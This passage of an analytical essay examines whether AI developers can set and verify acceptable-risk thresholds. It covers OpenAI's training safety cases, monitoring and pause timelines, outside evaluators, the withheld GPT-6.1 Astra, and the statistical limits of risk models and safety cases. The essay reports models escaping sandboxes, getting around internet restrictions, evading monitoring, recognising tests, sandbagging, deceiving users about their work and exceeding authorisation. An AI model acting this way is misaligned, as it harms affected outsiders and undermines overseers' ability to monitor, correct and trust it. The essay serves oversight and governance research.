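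This is a marginal standard, and a company could satisfy it repeatedly while absolute risk grew. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attackers, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 90%. OpenAI could relax its own to 95%. Attackers can already use the rival's model, so this adds little overall risk, and 95% is still more protective than 90%. If the rival then drops to 80%, OpenAI could drop to 85% for the same reasons. After two reasonable-looking steps, 15% of attackers would get past OpenAI's safeguards instead of 1%.

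A company in this position can reply that keeping its safeguards at 99% would block some legitimate users and protect almost nobody, since attackers would use the other model. That may be true, but it shows only that the company's own contribution to the risk is small, not that the total risk is acceptable. An honest safety case could state that the total risk is above the company's limit and that holding back this model would barely reduce it, so that readers would know they needed a common rule.

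The assessment of company frameworks found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively over time. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it has to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. It also reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incidents. Companies can therefore hold back without a stated limit, but outsiders can't use one such decision to predict what would cause the next.

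### Safety cases for training

In late September 2026, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training, before a model reaches release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

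The guidelines cover training a model to behave as intended, containing it and monitoring it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends that developers keep unalterable records of what agents do, track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set "blocking thresholds" for that recognition. Such a threshold would be an acceptance criterion that evaluators could check without estimating the probability of a disaster. But a developer would still have to choose the level, and a model that recognised 5% of tests might be more dangerous than one that recognised 50%, depending on what it did with the knowledge.

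*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, describes how OpenAI would decide on a training run. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case, assesses the risk independently and presents both in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and either the head of the research division or a vice-president, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run answer for its safety in their performance reviews.

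The dissent report and the vetoes are improvements because one manager can't approve a run alone. But a reviewer might veto a run either because she doubts the evidence or because she accepts it and thinks the risk is too high. OpenAI could distinguish these reasons by asking each reviewer to record her estimate of the risk and, separately, the largest risk she would accept. If all three reviewers agreed on the estimate but set very different limits, the company would learn that more testing was unlikely to resolve the dispute.

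OpenAI does state exact time limits for responding to a problem. Help Net Security reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert is about a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, or they are expected to pause the activity. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that a control system can stop output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order. A real violation could therefore continue for about an hour. Anyone can check whether OpenAI meets these limits, but whether an hour is short enough depends on what the model could do in that time and how much damage is tolerable.

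Another unstated threshold concerns what counts as an incident. The AI blogger thezvi praises the guidelines but wants attempted misbehaviour to count even if safeguards prevent it. Suppose a model tries to escape its isolated test environment, or sandbox, 20 times during training and the sandbox stops it every time. A company that counts only escapes would record no incidents, while one that counts attempts would record 20. Both records would be accurate, but a rule that paused training after five incidents would pause it only at the second company. thezvi also doubts that all the guidelines together would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

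Developers also have to decide how much harm training itself may cause to outsiders. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. thezvi quotes a critic, Sean Heelan, who thinks OpenAI assumes that training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. Heelan wants a guarantee, before training starts, that it won't interfere with other people's systems. thezvi would accept some expected interference if OpenAI could and did pay for all the damage. A threshold defined only by severe harm wouldn't settle which of these acceptance criteria applies to a small intrusion into somebody's server.

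In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the approach from training to release. A model passes through research, use by employees and external deployment, and needs a safety review before moving to each stage. During research, OpenAI is less certain of a model's behaviour, so it relies more on isolation and trains without live internet access. When employees start using the model, it gets more access and OpenAI relies more on it behaving well. At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". The Safety Advisory Group may review these judgements, and the board committee may oversee them.

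| Decision at OpenAI | Factual finding | What makes the risk acceptable | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy a model with a High capability | What the model can do and how well the safeguards work | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Start or continue a frontier training run | Evidence on the model's behaviour, containment and monitoring | No senior reviewer vetoes the safety case | Senior research and safety leaders |
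| Move a model to the next stage | Tests of the model and its protections | The protections are "sufficient" | OpenAI, through a safety review |

Outsiders have begun to check some of the facts. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, to assess its models and safeguards, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to assess four claims:

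- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not draw out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

All four claims are factual. If Apollo found that a model had attempted subversion twice in a million tasks, the third claim would be false, but OpenAI would still have to decide whether to keep using the model. The developer therefore still sets the standard for acceptable risk, even though outsiders check part of the evidence.

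Outside reviewers' checks can still matter a great deal. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after one got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, and resumed on 1 October. Three weeks later, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Even a reviewer who fully accepted OpenAI's standard might have wanted that verification before calling the protections sufficient.

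### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said in a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted by thezvi that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed what users had authorised. It did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done, and it continued tasks without permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further for future releases.

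OpenAI's decision to give up a planned release is probably the best example of judgement working well without a stated risk level. A limit on the probability of events with 1,000 deaths might not have stopped the release, since nobody could say how much a somewhat more deceptive assistant adds to that probability.

But Jain's published explanation gives only the direction of the change from the model's predecessor. The quoted interview includes no scores and no maximum rate of deception that the model exceeded. OpenAI may have had such a limit internally. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, it described an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use, and any test that can block a model needs some pass mark. In November, the company said it holds back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Jain's explanation doesn't show whether GPT-6.1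 Astra failed an existing standard or whether managers looked at the results and decided they were too bad.

OpenAI's rule for releasing models affects what to expect from its next decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which misled users in 2% of test tasks, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which did so in 4%. If the rule is that a new model must not be worse than the old one, GPT-6.1 Astra fails. If the rule is a limit of 5%, both models pass, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for some other reason. If the limit is 1%, both fail, and OpenAI should not have released GPT-6 Astra.

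If the rule is that each new model must be no worse than the last, nobody needs to choose an absolute limit. But test results vary by chance, so a company would probably tolerate slightly worse results. If it allowed each model's deception rate to be up to a tenth higher than the last model's, a rate of 2% could rise to about 5.2% after ten models without any of them breaking the rule.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the decision was part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. His explanation is compatible with Jain's, since users don't want a deceptive assistant. But it makes the decision weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model that users loved and that endangered other people.

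### Scores for twelve companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, scored twelve companies' frameworks on how much the companies had committed to in writing. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, used 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a score on each criterion, with quotations and reasons.

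Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best in the group on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median | Best practice from all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

Stating an acceptable level of risk belongs to the last area, and every company scored below 25% on it. Companies have no good example of this to copy from a competitor, although they do have one for governance. Governance was also often weak. Only Anthropic documented in detail a role similar to an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

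These scores don't show that the companies' models are dangerous. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect what companies do, that they scored whether a commitment was present and not how good it was, and that scoring involved subjective judgement. They also note that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The companies have had time to change their policies since the scoring.

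Using the scores against this view is also somewhat circular, because the criteria include stating a risk tolerance, so a company that rejects stated risk levels on principle will lose marks for it. The companies still can't dismiss the result entirely, because their terms were criticised for lacking measurable conditions of any kind, "quantitative or qualitative". A company could have defined "severe" by describing specific outcomes, without giving any probability.

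### Unnoticed changes and false precision

Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders can't easily examine a risk tolerance that is only implicit in a company's choice of safeguards. People can also compare later decisions with a stated tolerance. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily distinguish such weakening from sensible adaptation without a record of changes.

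Suppose a company requires safeguards that stop 99% of attackers for one model and 97% for the next. It might have learned that only a third as many groups would attempt an attack, so the risk is unchanged, or it might have decided to accept three times as much risk. If it had published a risk limit of 10⁻⁵, it would have to explain the new estimate or announce a new limit, but a company that had promised only "sufficient" safeguards could truthfully call both sets sufficient without doing either.

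Defenders of current practice reply that a stated number would be false precision. If a company reports an estimated risk of 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ against a limit of 10⁻⁷, readers will assume the model passed, although the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. Calling the risk "low" at least avoids implying more precision than the evidence supports.

This is a good objection to publishing a precise estimate, because the estimate can be more precise than the evidence supports. It doesn't apply to the limit, which is a decision and can be as precise as the people setting it choose. A company could write that it accepts a yearly probability of at most 10⁻⁵ and that its best estimate for this model is between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴. Readers would learn that the company can't show it has met its own limit. They would learn much less if it rated one model's risk "very low" and the next model's "low",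 since the second rating could mean twice the risk or a thousand times as much.

If a company treats its risk limit as binding, it may never be able to release a model, because the top of its estimated risk range will usually exceed the limit. If it releases the model despite exceeding the limit, the limit seems to have little effect. Koessler and colleagues avoid this dilemma by proposing that the limit inform decisions without determining them. However, a limit that companies may override gives less protection against motivated reasoning.

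Companies could publish the pass marks for their tests before running them, which would answer much of the criticism without requiring them to estimate the probability of a disaster. OpenAI could have announced the highest rate of deception it would accept from GPT-6.1 Astra on a fixed set of tasks, and published the result. Evaluators can count how often a model misleads users in those tasks, so the number would not be falsely precise. Everyone would also be able to see if OpenAI later allowed a higher rate for GPT-6.2.

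## Whether evidence can show that a risk is below the threshold

Evaluators can count how often a model misleads users in a fixed set of tasks, so anyone can check whether it met a published pass mark. Counting doesn't work for events that should happen once in ten million years, because they are too rare to observe. If no evidence could show that a model's yearly probability of causing a disaster is below 10⁻⁷, that limit could not guide a decision to release the model. A developer that rejects numerical limits has a similar problem, because it still needs grounds for believing that models below its capability thresholds are safe enough.

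### Waiting for a disaster

The most direct evidence would come from running the model and seeing what happens. If disasters occur independently at a constant rate of r a year, the probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, an observer has to wait until this probability falls to 5%. For a rate of 10⁻⁷, that takes

T = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million years

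This is the reasoning behind the 3,000 clean tests, applied to years instead of tests. At the same confidence level, ten years without a disaster would show only that the rate is below 0.3 a year, a bound three million times the limit.

Running more copies of the model doesn't shorten the wait. The limit covers a whole deployment, so a million copies running for a year provide only one year of evidence. Pooling the records of 50 different models would reduce the wait to 600,000 years, but only if the models were similar enough for one model's record to be evidence about another.

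The argument comes from software engineering. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, pointed out that testing cannot establish the extremely low failure rates people want from safety-critical software, because the tests would take far too long.

Observation is much better at showing that a risk is above the threshold than that it is below it. If a model caused a disaster in its first year, hardly anyone would still believe that the yearly probability was one in ten million. But the purpose of a threshold is to stop the model before that happens.

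### Breaking a harm into steps

The alternative is risk modelling. Analysts break a harm into steps, estimate each one from tests or expert opinion, and combine the estimates. Suppose attackers make 10 attempts a year to cause a disaster with a model's help, and each attempt has to get through four steps. If attackers succeed at each step 1% of the time, the yearly probability of a disaster is

10 × 0.01⁴ = 10⁻⁷

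Evaluators can test whether the success rate at a step is below 1%. About 300 failures in a row would make them 95% confident that it is, so 1,200 trials could cover all four steps. A few months of trials therefore seem able to replace 30 million years of waiting.

The reduction comes from multiplying the four probabilities, which is correct only if success at one step does not change the probability of success at the next. The table shows what happens when this or another assumption is wrong.

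| What is really true | Yearly probability | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| All the assumptions | 10⁻⁷ | Equal |
| Attackers make 100 attempts a year | 10⁻⁶ | 10 times |
| Each step succeeds 2% of the time | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 16 times |
| Attackers who pass the first step succeed at each later one 10% of the time | 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 times |
| One attempt a year uses an overlooked route with only two steps | About 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 times |

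The fourth row is quite plausible, since the people who get through the first step will mostly be the skilled ones. Evaluators who tested each step on a fresh group of volunteers would never notice this pattern. To confirm directly that a whole attempt succeeds only once in 100 million times, they would need about 300 million attempts, which is the original problem again. Butler and Finelli raised the same objection to software that relies on separately written programs to back each other up, since nobody can confirm by testing that such programs fail independently at very low rates.

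### Risk models for cyberattacks

Researchers have begun to build models like this for AI. In the pilot study *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts estimated the chance of successfully creating working malware, one step of a cyberattack. They put it at 25% without a language model and at 30–35% with the language models of the time.

That effect is small and its range is fairly narrow, but effects multiply across the steps of an attack. If an attack had six steps and AI helped equally with each, the chance of completing all six would rise by a factor of between 3 (1.2⁶) and 7.5 (1.4⁶). A disagreement of five percentage points about one step would become a 2.5-fold disagreement about the whole attack.

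*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does, to give the expected damage in dollars per year. The researchers first estimated the risk without AI from past incidents and published statistics, and one expert checked each of these baselines.

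The researchers then used two sets of 40 hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, to connect AI models' test scores to the risk. They asked how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one of the nine attacks, discussed their disagreements and answered again. For the other attacks, language models gave estimates in the role of experts. Under the procedure in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), each expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval for every quantity. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and combines them to produce a spread of possible totals.

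In the models, AI available at the time increased the risk in seven of the nine cases. The experts' answers varied much more for quantities such as the number of attackers than for probabilities, which can't go above 100%. They also varied more for harder tasks. This makes it harder to apply a risk limit to frontier AI, because the estimates are least certain for the most capable systems.

The simulated experts gave lower totals and narrower ranges than the human experts. Narrower ranges are better only if they usually contain the right answer, and nobody yet knows whether these do. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers to help experts find out where they disagree with each other. Rough numbers are useful for that, but they don't help a developer show that it has met a limit.

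Estimates of how many times AI multiplies a risk are probably more reliable than estimates of the total risk. If analysts overstate the number of attackers by a factor of ten both with and without AI, the errors cancel in the ratio, but the total is still too high when they compare it with a threshold of 10⁻⁷.

How wrong the total could be depends on whether the errors in the four quantities have a common cause. Suppose each true value could be up to three times higher or lower than the best guess. If the errors are unrelated, some will offset others, and the total could be wrong by a factor of about 3² = 9. If they all go in the same direction, it could be wrong by a factor of 3⁴ = 81. The method uses the same experts for the whole model because estimating one quantity helps them estimate the next, but this makes shared errors more likely, since someone who underrates AI at one step may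 well underrate it at all of them.

The quantity with the widest range also tends to account for most of the uncertainty in the total. If the number of attackers could be wrong by a factor of 100 and the other three quantities by a factor of 3 each, the total could be wrong by a factor of about 150. Measuring the other three perfectly would only reduce this to 100. A developer can therefore spend heavily on better tests of its model without learning much about the total risk.

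### Confidence in a long argument

A safety case depends on many claims besides the risk estimate, and doubts about those claims also accumulate. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The argument was roughly that staff would detect any new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days, and that no such attack would do more than $1 billion of damage in that time.

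This part had only seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reader would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component, because seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%. If the reader were only 95% confident in each, and the doubts were independent, confidence in the conclusion would fall to 0.95⁷, or about 70%. For a full safety case with 50 such components, the reader would need 99.9% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

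A confidence of 99.3% seems hard to justify for some of these components. One relied on a successful test of the emergency procedure for taking the model offline, and a reviewer could object that staff might not follow it under pressure. Another used the damage from earlier attacks to infer how much an AI-enabled attack could do in seven days. Even 95% confidence would be too low for the worst harms, because the remaining 5% doubt would be far larger than a limit of 10⁻⁷.

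Barrett and colleagues suggest that supporting a claim with several different arguments might help. Two arguments that each deserve 95% confidence would together leave a doubt of 0.25% if their errors were unrelated, though two arguments based on the same tests would reduce doubt much less. They suggest that making a weaker claim might also help. A developer can be more confident that the chance of a billion-dollar loss is below 1% than that there is no risk. But this only helps if 1% is acceptable, so a developer struggling to gather enough evidence has a reason to argue for a laxer threshold.

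There is some reason to doubt the percentages. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety case practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of putting numbers on confidence and one had a positive view. Bloomfield and Rushby, whose method the study used, recommend using the figures to compare arguments and attach little significance to their absolute values. The 99.3% figure is therefore best understood as a warning about long arguments, and that warning would hold even if nobody could measure confidence that precisely.

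### Testing a model for stealth

The same lead author later organised an outside review of a real safety case. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming while the company used it internally. It said a scheming model would need to match the best humans at acting unnoticed and have a basic awareness of its own situation, such as how people were overseeing it. Gemini did poorly on tests of these abilities, so Google DeepMind concluded that it was not capable enough to cause such harm.

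Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, asked how much more likely the test results were if the safety case's claims were true than if they were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini was not reliably stealthy in the tasks it had been given, but only weak support for the more important claim that it lacked the stealth to cause severe harm in actual use. They found the same levels of support for the corresponding claims about its awareness.

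They gave these verdicts in words rather than probabilities because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found the process useful for examining it, but did not find the outputs useful.

One reason to doubt the wider claims is that the model might have failed on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. The reviewers noted that Google DeepMind had not ruled this out. A simple calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose that before testing there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model has a 10% chance of hiding its abilities throughout. A harmless model always fails the tests, and a dangerous one that isn't hiding always passes. If the model fails, the probability that it is dangerous is

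(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

More tests of the same kind would not reduce the chance that the model is hiding its abilities, because a model that hides them would fail every test. To show that the risk is anywhere near 10⁻⁷, evaluators would need a different kind of evidence, such as a reliable way to detect hiding.

The reviewers also disputed whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital placed over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases the software had access to important systems and ordinary checks failed, although nobody was hiding anything.

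Whether these are good counterexamples depends partly on what "severe" means. Google DeepMind's safety case didn't define it, and the company had written elsewhere that this was for society to decide. The reviewers had to define it themselves, as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike meets that definition, but Knight Capital doesn't. Without a threshold, reviewers can't settle which past events are evidence against the argument.

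Six people spent about four person-months on the review, with little input from Google DeepMind. They couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to make a decision or had written it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a real deployment. They praised the company for publishing the safety case and said the gaps in it reflected the state of the field.

### Putting a number on severe harm

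In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026) tried to reuse the Gemini argument for a hypothetical customer, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people and wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' code. A threshold of $1 billion would be far too high for RobotCorp, so they replaced "severe harm" with a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The claim became that the agent had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such harm over the next three months.

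This claim is much clearer but in some ways harder to support, because it covers accidents that the original left out. Supporting it by direct observation would take about 30,000 three-month periods without such harm, or 7,500 years. The limit also includes harm over the robots' whole lifetime, so the company would have to wait years to learn whether even one three-month period had led to such harm.

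Having a numerical threshold let the team divide the risk. They allowed 1 in 20,000 for harm caused by malicious people, 1 in 40,000 for mistakes, and 1 in 40,000 for scheming. They stopped relying mainly on Gemini's inability to scheme and added controls, such as having two people review safety-relevant code and giving the robots physical limits that no software could override.

Engineers can test controls like these. For example, if reviewers catch all of 300 harmful changes planted in the code, the company can be 95% confident that reviewers miss fewer than 1 in 100. If the agent attempts one harmful change every three months, the two controls together can let through no more than 1 in 40,000, so the physical limits have to stop all but 1 in 400 of the changes that reviewers miss (1/100 × 1/400 = 1/40,000). Showing this would take about 1,200 trials of the robots without a failure. That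 is a realistic amount of work, but the planted changes would have to resemble what a scheming agent would write, and the two controls would have to fail independently.

The team had not yet gathered the evidence for the new controls, and they listed the lack of any derivation for the 1 in 10,000 figure as an open problem. Their draft also allocates the whole 1 in 40,000 to harm that reaches people through the robots' code, which leaves nothing for harm that the agent might do through the company's own systems. For that harm, the draft claims only an "acceptable residual risk" and sets no numerical limit, although the top claim has one.

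They responded by changing the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to keep paying for developing controls and collecting evidence. RobotCorp can reverse that funding decision cheaply, so it can reasonably make it with much weaker evidence. The number made the original claim easier to criticise and to plan for, but there is no sign that it made the claim easier to prove. The example is also fictional, and the team trying out the method had support from its developer.

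### What a safety margin can repair

A developer that doubts its estimates can leave a safety margin. If its limit is 10⁻⁷, it might release only models with an estimated risk below 10⁻⁸. This works well against errors of roughly known size. In the example with four uncertain quantities, a margin of 10 would cover the factor of 9 from unrelated errors, but not the factor of 81 from shared errors or the factor of 150 when the number of attackers is very uncertain.

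Analysts can't easily tell which of these cases applies, because they have no record of past predictions about AI disasters to check. The size of the margin is therefore another guess. A developer could choose a margin of 1,000 to be safe, but it would then have to defend an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰, which depends even more heavily on assumptions it can't test.

Margins on capability tests also help in only some cases. Acting at half the red line protects a developer if better prompting or tools later double the model's success rate. It doesn't protect against a model that scores 0% because it is hiding its abilities, since 0% is below any threshold the developer could set. A margin on a stealth test also wouldn't prevent a disaster like the CrowdStrike outage, which required no stealth.

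A margin therefore can't make up for an analysis that omits a route to harm or a test that measures the wrong thing. Those problems require different evidence or controls that work even when the analysis is wrong, such as the physical limits on RobotCorp's robots.

### Results that would favour each kind of threshold

Numerical thresholds would be more useful if risk models accurately predicted common harms. The cyber models estimate yearly damage in dollars, so researchers could compare these estimates with actual losses from phishing and ransomware. If the estimates were usually within a factor of three, and separate groups of experts reached similar totals, a regulator could reasonably use them to enforce limits on those harms. Laxer limits are also easier to check directly. Showing that a risk is below 1 in 100 a year takes 300 system-years without an event, which 50 similar AI systems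 could provide in six years.

Success in predicting ransomware losses would be much weaker evidence that the same method can show whether a risk meets a 10⁻⁷ limit on events with 1,000 deaths. Attackers may never have completed the steps that matter most for a rare disaster, and there would be no losses to compare with the predictions.

The case for capability thresholds would be stronger if test results reliably predicted what people could do with a model, even if experts still disagreed about how many people would try. The thresholds already work reasonably well for weak models because, as Mougan and colleagues point out, a model that clearly fails simplified tasks is unlikely to succeed in real conditions. A developer can make this argument without estimating the probability of a disaster, but it no longer applies once models begin to pass those tasks. Barrett and colleagues expect that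 claims of inability will probably no longer be viable for the most capable systems, given the stealth and awareness that OpenAI's agents showed in the attack on Hugging Face.

If expert groups' estimates of the same risk differed by a factor of 1,000, whether a model met a numerical limit would depend mostly on which experts the developer had hired. If models could also recognise tests and hide their abilities, a low score would be weak evidence that a model lacked those abilities. Even then, developers could still keep the model away from important systems, release it in small, reversible steps, or decide not to build it.

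Licensing authorities in other industries approve systems that no one can test to the required limit. Barrett and colleagues note that they routinely do this for systems that don't exist yet, using evidence from earlier designs, component tests and mature theory. Frontier AI has earlier models and component tests, but no mature theory of when a model that behaves well in testing will behave well in use. On present evidence, no developer could show that a highly capable model with broad access to important systems has a yearly probability of disaster below 10⁻⁷.
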